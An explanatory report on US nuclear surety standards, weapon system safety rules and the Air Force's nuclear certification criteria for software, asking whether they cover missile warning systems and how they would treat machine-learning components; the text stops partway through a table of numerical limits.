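# US nuclear surety rules and the nuclear certification of software: whether they cover missile warning, and how they treat machine learning

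## Nuclear surety, weapon control and missile warning: the background

Nuclear surety is the US government's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons and of the systems that carry and launch them. As part of nuclear surety, the Air Force must certify software before using it in nuclear operations, and it has written detailed criteria for doing so. Those criteria developed around the equipment people use to arm, launch or release a weapon. The United States also runs a large network of satellites, radars and computers that warns of an incoming attack. An error in this network could contribute to a nuclear war even if no weapon malfunctioned, and it is much less clear which safety rules apply to the network.

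### What surety means

The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) states in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and must never detonate otherwise. The department's formal definition of surety, in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), is broader and covers all the policies, procedures, controls and actions that guard against incidents, unauthorized detonation and any loss of the weapon's effectiveness. Four surety standards state what these safeguards, known as "positive measures", must prevent. The measures range from a switch inside a warhead to a rule about who may stand near it.

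The Department of Defense defines "prevent" here as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that this is not an absolute assurance. In normal conditions, before a weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, its chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In a fire, a plane crash or another credible accident, the limit is one in a million per accident. A nuclear detonation here means any nuclear release of energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT.

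Nuclear engineers distinguish reliability, the probability that a weapon will perform as its designers intended, from safety, which concerns how it fails. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) illustrates the difference with prearming, the step that configures a weapon so that a later action can start the sequence leading to detonation. If an operator consents to prearm and the software loses the message, the weapon is not prearmed. The Air Force considers this a reliability problem but not a safety concern. It is a safety problem if the message gets through, the operator then withdraws consent, and a software failure leaves the weapon prearmed against the operator's wishes.

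For that second case, the Department of the Air Force suggests putting a small device between the main processor and the weapon function. Its only job is to check for a regular "keep alive" message and switch the function off if the messages stop. The main program can then crash without leaving the weapon prearmed. All of this requires a safe state to fall back to.

### The control chain

Only the President may order the use of US nuclear weapons. Within a weapon system, the Air Force describes a chain that begins with human intent (the action of an authorized person) and ends in a critical function (one that readies a nuclear weapon for use). The actions and messages that connect the two are called critical signals.

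On a bomber, for example, someone enters a code into a Permissive Action Link, a coded lock that authorizes use of the weapon. The crew consents to prearming and can still withdraw that consent. Software turns the consent into data and passes it between programs or over a digital bus, a shared line connecting the aircraft's computers, until it reaches the equipment holding the weapon. Release separates the bomb from the aircraft. Arming readies the bomb so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. In a ground-launched missile, rocket motor ignition takes the place of release. A command to make the weapon safe again can also travel down the chain, and failure to deliver it is the kind of fault described in the prearming example.

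The last safeguards are physical. The Department of Defense explains that designers enclose the parts essential to detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy from lightning, a power surge or a premature signal. Energy can pass through this barrier only by way of switches called stronglinks, and modern requirements call for two independent ones in each firing set. One lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses that represents human intent. The weapon must not store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. Any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position. The other stronglink typically responds to a pattern that a sensing subsystem supplies once the warhead has followed its expected flight path. Designers also include weaklinks, parts that are needed for detonation but fail early in heat or under shock, so that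 the weapon can no longer detonate by the time a stronglink fails.

So the chain starts with a person, and near its end is a lock that will not open without a person's input. The software in between must transmit a person's intention accurately and never generate one itself.

### The warning chain

The President needs information before giving such an order and a means of sending it. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, provides both. The 2014 edition of the U.S. Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* divides the work into five functions: situation monitoring, decision making, force direction, force management and planning. NC3 is a "system of systems" spread across the armed services and commands. The 2014 edition includes missile warning sensors and the computers of Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment among the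 NC3 systems.

That last name, usually shortened to ITW/AA, refers to the US system that detects an attack and judges its nature and size. In its budget request for 2021, the U.S. Air Force says the part at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado combines missile launch and air surveillance information from "certified" sources. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, had its own certification for warning data, so the word "certified" does not show that those sources have been through nuclear certification, the process that weapon software has to pass.

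Much of what the public can learn about the chain comes from a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) examines it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET stands for nuclear detonation). He warns that the command may have since replaced the instruction, but thinks the main design still holds.

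Missile warning starts with infrared sensors on satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. A control station at Buckley in Colorado turns the satellite data into event reports and sends the strategic ones over the ITW/AA network. Large radars provide a second kind of evidence. In 2011 they were in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and another radar, PARCS, characterized attacks. Strategic Command calls this pairing dual phenomenology. Heat and radar reflections are different physical effects, so a disturbance that causes an error in one sensor is less likely to cause one in the other.

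The reports are then processed. The network sends the same report over a fast path that might not survive an attack and a slower path that should, so a computer at the correlation center has to discard the second copy before it is mistaken for a second event. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022), the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain combines data from space and ground around the clock and controls changes to the ITW/AA network.

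People then judge whether there is a threat. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defense command, is responsible for the official assessment to the President and the Canadian prime minister if North America appears to be under attack (DeGering 2016, *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*). *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how this worked at the time. NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a "missile display conference" with the other command posts, and the director quickly told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. Most launches went no further. According to a 1985 naval thesis cited by Hayes, only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference. No comparable recent figures are public. The system also serves the Secretary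 of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who advise the President.

Strategic Command divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, and notification means passing the result to command centers. In each role, performance is tied to the rate of anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance between the two, but the instruction says the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". For regional missile warning, where flight times are short, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. The Theater Event System, which provides regional warning, uses some of the same satellites as ITW/AA but is not part of it. Strategic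 warning has to be both timely and unambiguous. Hayes thinks this demand is often misleading, if not delusional, because real information tends to be degraded.

As publicly described, the warning chain ends with officers giving national leaders a judgment, while the control chain ends with a change to a weapon. The consequences of failure also differ, because a control system that stops producing output can usually fall back to a safe state, whereas a warning system that does so may be missing an attack.

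### Where a learned component could fit

A learned component, such as a neural network, is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. To distinguish missile exhaust from sunlight glinting off cloud, an engineer could write a rule with a brightness threshold and a time limit. Alternatively, the engineer could collect recordings of launches and glare, and use a training procedure to adjust a network's parameters until it tells the two apart.

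Such a component could be used in at least three places in the warning chain. It could reject clutter at the detection stage. It could fuse tracks by deciding whether an infrared event and a radar track belong to the same missile. Or it could classify an attack by estimating what type of missile is in flight, what it threatens and how large the raid is. For the Theater Event System, Strategic Command distinguished between false reports, missed events, double releases (one missile reported under two track numbers) and mistyped events. A poor clutter filter would cause false reports or missed events, poor fusion would cause double releases, and a poor classifier would mistype events.

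These are possible uses. Hayes supposes in passing that the modernized system already has various AI applications, but he describes none of them.

### The documents and who applies them

The surety rules are layered. A 2014 manual gives the detailed procedures under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implements both in Air Force policy. The department's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) is the parent instruction for the more detailed Air Force rules. Those rules are the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023), separate safety rules for bombers, missiles and other systems, and two Department of the Air Force design manuals, one for whole weapon systems and one for software. The department's *Nuclear Certification Program*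 (2020), last amended in March 2026, sets out the steps of certification.

| Level | Document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DoD instruction | Department of Defense, DoDI 3150.02 (2024) | Policy, the four surety standards, who is responsible |
| DoD manual | Department of Defense, DoDM 3150.02 (2014, as amended) | Procedures for safety studies, reviews and approval of safety rules |
| Air Force policy directive | Department of the Air Force, DAFPD 91-1 (2026) | Carries the DoD documents into Air Force policy |
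| Air Force instructions | Department of the Air Force, DAFI 91-101 (2020, amended 2022) | The surety program, including safety design certification |
| | U.S. Air Force, AFI 91-102 (2023) | Safety studies and safety rules |
| | Department of the Air Force, DAFI 63-125 (2020, amended 2026) | The certification process |
| Air Force design manuals | Department of the Air Force, DAFMAN 91-118 (2020, amended 2023) | Design criteria for weapon systems |
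| | Department of the Air Force, DAFMAN 91-119 (2020, amended 2022) | Design criteria for software |

Some of these documents cite others that have since been replaced. The Air Force manuals take the four standards from DoDD 3150.02, the directive that the 2024 instruction replaced. The certification instruction still cites AFI 91-103, which DAFI 91-101 absorbed in 2020. The software manual may also change soon. The Air Force Safety Center was rewriting it in June 2025 and expected to publish later that year, according to the Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026 the official site still had the 2020 edition with its 2022 change, so it is worth checking for a newer edition before relying on it.

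Four bodies matter most to someone with software to certify:

- The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees surety across the department and approves the safety rules for each weapon system.
- The Air Force Safety Center sets the nuclear safety design criteria and certifies that a design meets them.
- The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center manages the certification program as a whole and signs the summary letter once every required action is complete.
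- The program office, which buys and maintains the weapon system, applies for certification, carries out the agreed plan and bears the final responsibility for meeting the software criteria.

Public documents only partly show whether these rules cover missile warning software. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, people and transport vehicles. The definition does not include satellites or radars by name. For the safety of nuclear command and control, the department refers to a separate directive, DoDD S-5210.81, which is classified.

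The other question is whether a learned component could pass the software criteria if they applied to it or someone chose to use them. The Department of the Air Force counts parameters and data files as software where they affect what a weapon system does, so classifying a neural network's parameters as data would not exempt them from review. But it also expects reviewers to be able to read and audit the source code, and developers to trace each safety requirement to an individual function. A neural network's behaviour is determined mostly by its parameters, which nobody writes by hand.

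## The four surety standards and the safety rules for each weapon system

The Air Force's criteria for software serve four surety standards, each a single sentence long, which the Department of Defense last revised in December 2024. The standards call for positive measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
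3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launching or releasing.

The first standard requires that a weapon produce no nuclear yield in a crash, fire or attack. It also covers jettison, because an aircrew in trouble may drop an unarmed weapon on purpose. "Incident" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The 2024 instruction defines a nuclear weapon incident as an intentional act, such as attempted theft or damage, by a suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist. The definition in the directive it replaced, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), also included accidents and acts of God.

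The second standard guards against people who have the means to use a weapon but no order to do so, such as a crew that decides to launch on its own. The third guards against unintended failures, in which a short circuit, a programming error or a technician's mistake sends the signal. It also covers the software fault that leaves a weapon prearmed after the operator has withdrawn consent. The fourth guards against unauthorized access to the weapon or its controls, whether to steal the weapon or to use it.

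All four standards describe events that must not happen. None requires the weapon to work when the President orders its use, although the department's broader definition of surety includes loss of effectiveness.

### From "adequate security" to "digital means"

Before the revision, the fourth standard was to "ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons" as governed by a separate security directive. That directive covers matters such as locks, fences, guard forces and access procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). In the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, officials explained the revision by saying that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, while the replacements for Cold War weapon systems rely more and more on digital technology.

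The new wording names an outcome to prevent, whereas the old standard asked for a level of protection and left the definition of adequate protection to another document. The new wording also adds attacks by "digital means", which the department defines as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, including hardware, firmware and software. The standard would therefore cover someone who planted malicious code in test equipment, even if they never went near a weapon.

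The instruction's glossary still defines "unauthorized access" as close physical proximity to a nuclear weapon. Read literally, this excludes remote intrusion, which would have to count as an "unauthorized action" instead. The standard covers both, so this probably makes no practical difference, but anyone writing requirements from the instruction should not rely on the glossary for the digital part of the standard.

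It is also doubtful whether the new wording is in force. Under paragraph 1.3 of the instruction, a change to the standards takes effect only after the department publishes implementing documents and the armed services revise their own. The existing documents apply until then.

This process was still incomplete in the summer of 2026. The Department of the Air Force reissued its surety policy directive in January 2026 to implement the 2024 instruction, but the directive does not restate the standards. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, its official list of manuals, still showed the 2014 edition of the manual that surety studies follow, last amended in May 2021. That edition has the old fourth standard, as does the 2023 U.S. Air Force instruction on safety studies. The software manual and the public edition of the Department of the Air Force's main surety instruction also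 predate the revision.

The January 2026 directive alone does not seem enough to bring the new standard into force, because paragraph 1.3 asks for both kinds of document and the department has not revised the manual. One could argue otherwise, but if this reading is right, a surety group meeting in July 2026 would still have judged a system against "adequate security". A program office with years of development left would be unwise to count on being judged by that standard, since the digital wording may well be in force by the time of its system's last study before entering service.

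### Environments and numerical limits

The third standard applies in "all normal and credible abnormal environments". Two documents written for each weapon define these environments. One, the military characteristics, specifies the performance and physical features the weapon must have. The other, the stockpile-to-target sequence, describes what happens to the weapon from storage through assembly, testing and transport to delivery.

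A weapon system must survive normal environments, such as routine storage or flight, without losing reliability. An abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, is one in which the Department of Defense no longer expects full reliability. A weapon may well stop working there, which is acceptable as long as it stays safe.

The instruction does not define "credible". Each armed service convenes a surety group, which reviews the possible abnormal environments and their hazards. The Department of Defense concedes that credible combinations of abnormal environments add risk and that their combined effects may not have been tested extensively. The 2024 instruction includes digital environments in the stockpile-to-target sequence but does not explain what an abnormal digital environment would be.

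The 2014 manual sets numerical limits for the warhead or bomb itself. One of them concerns one-point safety. If the weapon's conventional high explosive detonates at a single point, as it might in an impact, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The design must achieve this without relying on a nuclear safing device.

The other limits are for premature detonation caused by a malfunction of the weapon's own components:

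| Situation | Missile warhead | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | 1 in 10⁹ per lifetime, before launch | 1 in 10⁹ per lifetime, before the prearm signal |
| Abnormal environments | 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident, before launch | 1 in 10⁶ per exposure or accident, before the prearm signal |
| Later in the sequence | 1 in 10⁴, after launch and before the final arming signal | 1 in 10³, after the prearm signal, for a detonation that would endanger the aircraft |

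The limits become much looser once someone has launched the missile or prearmed the bomb. They also rest on the assumption that the weapon receives no input signals other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring, so they do not restrict how often an aircraft's computer may send a prearm signal by mistake. That failure comes under the third surety standard, which sets no numerical limit.

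It would be hard to attach one to some of the other standards. Engineers can test how often a switch fails in a fire, but they have no comparable failure rate for a crew member who decides to misuse a weapon. When a department surety group conducts a special study, it uses probabilistic risk assessments, where they exist, to help judge compliance with the first and third standards, but the manual does not suggest them for the second and fourth.

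### The surety group and its studies

Because the standards call for judgment, it matters who applies them. Each military department convenes a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group for a particular study and disbands it after accepting its report. The members come from the military departments, Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (a Pentagon agency that provides technical support on nuclear weapons) and, by agreement, the Department of Energy, which designs and builds the warheads. Members normally hold at least the rank of lieutenant colonel or its equivalent. No one who has had direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the system under study may serve.

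In the Air Force, the chief of weapons safety at the Safety Center normally chairs the group and votes only to break a tie. Six organizations have permanent votes: the Air Force's materiel and global strike commands, its headquarters offices for security forces and for strategic deterrence, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the Department of Energy. Others, including Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, vote when the study touches their responsibilities. Contractors and engineers can attend as advisers but can't vote. The group is therefore independent of those who built the system, but not of the Air Force commands that operate and support it.

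The Department of Defense recognizes six kinds of study, spread over the life of a weapon system:

| Study | When the group holds it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | After the design definition and cost study, before full-scale engineering | Design features and planned operations, while changes are still affordable |
| Preliminary | Normally after the preliminary design review, if the service wants one | Hardware, procedures and any design criteria unmet or waived |
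| Interim | Optional, when the design or planned operations have changed significantly | Whether the system can attain the standards |
| Pre-operational | Early enough for approved rules to be in place 60 days before service or first delivery | Whether the system meets the standards, and what its rules should be |
| Operational safety review | In the second year after approval of the first rules or, at the latest, after first delivery, then at least every five years | Operating history, live demonstrations and changes to the rules |
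| Special | After an accident, a modification or some other specific concern | That concern |

The later studies use two technical analyses. One of them, the unauthorized launch analysis, looks for ways people could deliberately defeat the safeguards, and the group uses it to judge compliance with the second standard. Analysts normally begin as soon as they have enough design data and update the work as the system changes. They consider the entire weapon system, including missiles, bombs, launch platforms, control and launching systems, and support systems. Warning sensors are not among the examples listed. The reports can contain details that would help someone misuse the weapon, so the department restricts them to people with a strict need to know.

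An inadvertent launch analysis examines how component failures, natural events and human mistakes could cause a launch, and relates to the third standard. It is usually a probabilistic risk assessment or a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For both kinds of analysis, the department acknowledges that it cannot completely eliminate the chance of such a launch.

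The study group may find that the system meets the standards, that it cannot verify this, or that the system falls short. If the system falls short, the group may draft rules that make it compliant, or rules "that permit continued operations with an identified vulnerability" while making operations as safe as the military requirement allows. A system may therefore stay in service with an unresolved weakness, so the standards are less absolute than their wording suggests. If conditions are hazardous, the chair can recommend immediate limits or a complete halt. Members who disagree with the majority write and sign a minority opinion, which goes forward with the report.

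### From draft to binding rule

Weapon system safety rules are the restrictions this process produces. They do not authorize any action with a weapon, but a service may not accept custody of a weapon system or operate it until its rules are in effect. The rules must therefore be approved in addition to the design being certified. General rules, which are the same for all systems, come from the Department of Defense, and specific rules come from the group's study of each system.

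The service's proposal package contains a technical description with the concept of operations, a description of the safety features, and the rules themselves. Under the department's schedule, which starts when the study ends, the service secretary submits the package by day 14 to the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear matters, whose office consults the Joint Staff and the Department of Energy by day 28. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is due to approve the rules by day 42, and the services distribute them by day 60. Officials must resolve objections from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before seeking approval, but need only consider those from the Department of Energy.

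The approval depends on the first two parts of the package staying the same in substance as what the surety group studied. A late software change that alters a safety feature could therefore undermine both the rules and the design certification.

If a service cannot wait, the Under Secretary may grant interim approval for up to six months. The approval covers custody, storage, maintenance, training and transport. It covers operations with nuclear weapons only if there is a valid release order, and it does not cover the use of the weapons in exercises.

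In the Air Force, the Chief of Safety signs the approved rules and publishes them as an instruction. After each operational review, held every five years, the service updates its rules or certifies by letter that the current ones are sufficient. A service may impose tighter restrictions at any time but may not change the rules on its own. The rules remain in force until the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rescinds them.

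### The rules for strike aircraft

One complete set of safety rules is public, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022). The rules apply, even in war, to the F-15E, F-16, F-35A and PA-200 Tornado, fighters that can carry either conventional weapons or B61 nuclear bombs. The Air Force last amended the document on December 4, 2024, thirteen days before the new surety instruction, and it still cites the old directive.

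The best known of them is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. While the weapon is in US custody, at least one of the people on the team must belong to the US armed forces. The rule makes it harder for one person to tamper with a weapon and makes honest mistakes more likely to be caught.

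Several rules protect the consent switch, which the aircrew uses to allow prearming. Before loading, the ground crew of an F-16 sets the switch to off, closes the guard over it, secures the guard with safety wire and adds a distinctively marked seal. Nobody can then move the switch, by accident or on purpose, without leaving evidence, although the seal is too weak to stop a determined person. A two-person team checks the seals before and after any task in the cockpit. If someone finds a seal broken, the unit must keep control of the system until it has resolved the matter. Before resealing the switch, the unit must also confirm that the aircraft's monitoring system shows the weapon in its safe state.

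Crews may also apply power to a loaded weapon only to monitor it or to carry out authorized operations on its Permissive Action Link (the coded lock), and they must keep this to a minimum. This leaves fewer chances for a faulty circuit or program to send a signal into the weapon.

Other rules guard against someone flying away with a weapon. During an engine run-up, a physical barrier must block an unauthorized takeoff. A loaded aircraft may not move under its own power without an authenticated message, unless the safety of the weapon system requires it. At bases where an allied air force would deliver the bombs, US custodians keep the bombs until an authenticated execution message arrives, and take back any that the aircraft do not use.

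To guard against accidents, the rules keep nuclear weapons apart from other explosives. In a shelter with a nuclear weapon in its underground vault, conventional munitions may not exceed 10,000 pounds of net explosive weight. Most must stay at least 15 feet from the vault, with special limits for shelters too small to allow that distance. A crew that expects to lose its aircraft or has to jettison a bomb must first make the weapon safe, if time and conditions permit. Where the aircraft allows it, the crew should also relock the Permissive Action Link and disable critical parts of the weapon.

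Units must get Air Force approval through nuclear certification before modifying the system that monitors and controls the weapon, the system that manages the aircraft's stores, or any other component affecting nuclear surety, "including software and procedures". This prevents a local fix or routine upgrade from changing the path between the consent switch and the bomb before specialists have reviewed it. Retraining a learned component would presumably count as a modification, since it changes how the software behaves.

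In an emergency, a commander may depart from most of these rules and report it afterwards. The two exceptions are that, without a valid nuclear control order, custodians may not hand weapons to allied forces and nobody may expend a weapon.

### The Navy and the Department of Energy

The Department of Defense manual binds all the military departments, so the Navy must convene surety groups, certify equipment and software, and propose safety rules for its own nuclear systems in the same way. Each service sets its own detailed design criteria, so an Air Force certification manual does not determine what the Navy requires for a submarine. The Navy has a vote in Air Force studies that involve its responsibilities, and the Air Force sends a member to another service's study if it uses the same weapon system.

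The Department of Energy has a parallel set of six standards for its laboratories, plants and transport operations, which it reissued on August 5, 2026, in *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*. The first two require a positive measure to interrupt each credible sequence of events leading to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the main explosive charge, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. Two more require measures against unauthorized access, damage, misuse and theft, and against malevolent acts that could lead to unauthorized use. The last two concern the design of new and refurbished weapons.

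Reviewers can check the requirement for two independent measures by counting them. The Department of Defense also calls for layers of protection, to reduce the potential for single points of failure, but its four standards don't specify how many. The Department of Energy ranks the measures as well, putting elimination of the hazard first, then engineered features, preferably passive ones, and then procedures. If an operation lacks the second measure but achieves adequate safety by other means, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security has to approve it.

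For weapon designs, the order repeats the limits of one in a billion, one in a million and one-point safety. The two departments differ slightly on the word "prevent". The Department of Energy takes it to imply an absolute assurance, which nobody can guarantee but which must remain a primary goal. The Department of Defense defines it as minimizing the possibility.

A companion order of the same date, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), requires the agency that manages the warheads to provide a voting member for the military surety groups. A senior official there must also formally agree or disagree with every set of safety rules the military proposes. Disputes the two sides cannot settle go to their joint body, the Nuclear Weapons Council.

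The Department of Energy also has a program against sabotage of weapons and of the equipment that produces them. It includes "digital assurance", which means controls to make sure that software, firmware, processors and other digital parts work as required and that nobody has subverted them. One purpose is to prevent an attacker from making a weapon unusable when the President orders its use, a danger that the four military standards do not mention. A classified attachment to the department's order specifies how long use control equipment must delay an unauthorized user.

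## Critical signals: which software is covered and how it must behave

A program office certifying software must first identify which parts of it can affect the use of a nuclear weapon. The Department of the Air Force accepts that not every component of a weapon system matters to nuclear safety. It requires the program office to find those that do by tracing every critical signal from human intent to the critical function.

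The resulting critical signal analysis maps each signal's route and lists every component on it, along with the effect each component could have on the signal and the protections against that effect. The program office includes the analysis in its certification documents for any component that is on such a route or connects to one that is. The analysis must be detailed enough to show which signals a later software update could affect. Program offices are also responsible for designing the system so that the components affecting critical signals rarely need updates, which is much easier before engineers settle the architecture.

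There are seven types of critical signal:

| Signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Unlocks the weapon for use, normally through a Permissive Action Link code |
| Prearm, or prearm consent | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | Ignites the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
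| Navigation validation | Confirms the location of the target before the weapon enables its fuze |
| Safing | Puts the weapon in a state in which a launch or release would not cause a nuclear detonation, or prevents the launch or release |

Navigation validation is on the list because a weapon that arms correctly can still head for the wrong place. The Department of the Air Force's manual for whole weapon systems (2023) requires a guided missile to check that its course leads to an authorized target, and to inhibit a nuclear yield if it cannot confirm this. The targeting data inside the weapon system need the same protection as a critical signal, but the mission planning software that helps prepare them is exempt.

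Unlike the other signals, safing restores safety features that the weapon system has disabled. Software may send a safing command on its own when it detects a failure, because the Air Force treats the human intent behind the command as implicit. It may pass on a prearm signal but may never originate one without a human action. Software can therefore endanger safety by producing an unauthorized signal or by failing to send a safing command.

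### Which software the criteria cover

Under paragraph 2.2 of the software manual, the Department of the Air Force applies its criteria to:

1. software that receives, stores, processes or sends data used to authorize, target or monitor a nuclear weapon, to prearm, arm, launch or release it, or to make it safe;
2. software written specifically to control essential facility systems, meaning systems in a maintenance or storage facility that directly affect the four surety standards;
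3. programmable logic devices and custom chips that handle data for any of the weapon functions just listed;
4. test software that checks the interface between the delivery platform and the warhead or bomb, or checks critical components before anyone installs or uses them;
5. any other software that interfaces with software of these kinds.

This is broader than the table of signals suggests. The word "monitor" brings in programs that only display a weapon's status, and programs that only store the relevant data are also covered. Custom chips count because engineers write their logic in a design language, which can contain mistakes or hidden sabotage much as software code can. The last item could cover a great deal of ordinary software, but usually the developer only has to retest the connection after a change.

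Three kinds of facility software are excluded. The first is software built into a commercial component that the facility uses as intended, provided that every identical component contains the same software and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorization. The second is licensed commercial or open source software that has been on the market for at least five years. The third is software for which the Safety Center determines that a failure could not harm safety as the four standards define it, because other features protect the facility system. The program office should describe any excluded software and explain the exclusion in its certification documents.

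The National Security Agency certifies the software in the coding equipment it supplies, and the Department of Energy qualifies software for its own equipment. The Air Force accepts this software without further design certification, but only if the operating and development environments are identical to those in which the agency qualified it. The development environment includes the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. If the Air Force moves a Department of Energy program that performs nuclear functions onto its own hardware, the program office must start certification.

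The Safety Center makes the final decision on which criteria apply. A program office that cannot meet a criterion, or is unsure whether it can, should apply for a formal exception, called a deviation.

### Tracing a prearm message

Software can fall under paragraph 2.2 without being nuclear critical. That label, which brings the strictest treatment, depends on whether a component "impacts" a critical signal. Either of two conditions is enough:

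- The component's design lets it assign meaning to the signal. It can tell, for example, that a message is a command to prearm.
- The component could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. This condition does not apply if the receiver can verify that the message is intact and valid, and the receiver should also be able to verify who sent it.

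The Air Force illustrates the test with a component that converts a prearm signal from one digital form to another. Suppose a bomber has such a converter, and a crew member moves the consent switch. A processor in the cockpit reads the switch, composes a prearm message, encrypts it and adds a code for checking its integrity. The converter then translates the message from one data bus format to another. At the weapon station, a second processor decrypts the message, checks it and sends the prearm command to the weapon.

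| Component | Can it interpret the message? | Could it turn another message into a valid prearm command? | Nuclear critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit processor | Yes, it composes the message | Yes | Yes |
| Converter | No, it has no key | No, the receiver would reject the altered message | Not on account of the prearm message |
| Weapon station processor | Yes, it decrypts the message | Yes | Yes |

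The converter handles every bit of the prearm message but has no safety impact on it, because the message is protected. If it were unprotected, a fault in the converter could change a harmless status message into a prearm command, and the weapon station could not detect the change. Encryption alone may not be enough, because it hides a message's content but does not always reveal changes to it, so the example includes an integrity check.

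If the same converter also carries safing commands, it could lose one without ever interpreting it, and a receiver cannot check a message that never arrives. The Air Force classes any software that can prevent the transmission of a safing command as nuclear critical, so on a strict reading the converter would qualify. A designer could avoid this with the small device described earlier, which switches off the critical functions when regular "keep alive" messages stop, so the weapon would be safe if the converter failed.

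Program offices have a strong incentive to have few nuclear critical components, but a component can become nuclear critical by sharing memory with one that already is. If a map display and the prearm routine use the same memory, a bug in the display could overwrite the data that represent a critical signal. The Air Force recommends putting such components on separate single-core processors or using an operating system that strictly divides the memory between them. Assigning them to different cores of one chip does not generally solve the problem, because the cores usually share memory and cache.

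### Controlling energy and controlling information

How much safety depends on software varies with the design of the weapon system. The Air Force distinguishes two ways of controlling a critical function. Its *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) describes them most clearly.

Under the energy control concept, a critical function operates when it receives a high-energy electrical signal, while other functions use very little energy. Safety depends on the switches and other controls that keep the high-energy signal away from the weapon until the crew properly removes them. Under the information control concept, a critical function responds only to a uniquely coded message. Evaluators assume the worst case for electrical power, so they don't count keeping energy out as a safeguard. Safety depends on how unlikely anything else in the system, or a stray signal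 from outside, is to match the code.

Older systems use either energy control or information control, and many in service combine the two. Department of the Air Force rules require critical circuits that rely on energy control to be physically and electrically isolated from all other circuits. When technicians monitor or test an explosive device, the current must stay at no more than one-tenth of the highest level at which the most sensitive component will not fire. With information control, the information needed to generate the prearm signal must be physically unavailable to the signal generator until the moment of use, and the system must erase it after sending the signal. Authorization must always use information control.

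A program that operates a switch can do harm by operating it at the wrong time, while a program that composes a coded message can also get the message wrong or keep a copy where another program could find it. Information control therefore relies more on the software behaving correctly, and many of the detailed rules on data address this problem.

Some criteria apply whichever concept the designers choose. The failure or accidental operation of a single component must not authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Before authorized nuclear actions begin, two independent human errors or unauthorized acts must not do so either. Critical functions also need separate commands. To launch a missile, the system must send one command to arm the ignition system and another to ignite the motor. If the ignition command arrives without the arming command, nothing should happen. Aircraft similarly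 use an unlock command and a release command, along with a lock that physically holds the weapon in place. The lock must fail in the locked position and must relock if the crew withdraws consent.

A missile weapon system must not contain enough information to generate a launch before it receives an Emergency Action Message, the encrypted message that authorizes action with nuclear weapons. However a program at the launch site failed before then, it would therefore still lack some of the information needed for a launch.

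### Numerical limits

The Department of Defense limits how often a warhead may detonate because of its own faults, but those limits assume that the weapon receives no improper commands. The Department of the Air Force addresses that gap with limits on how often the rest of the weapon system may activate a critical function by mistake. The probability of each event must be less than the figure shown:

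| Function | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
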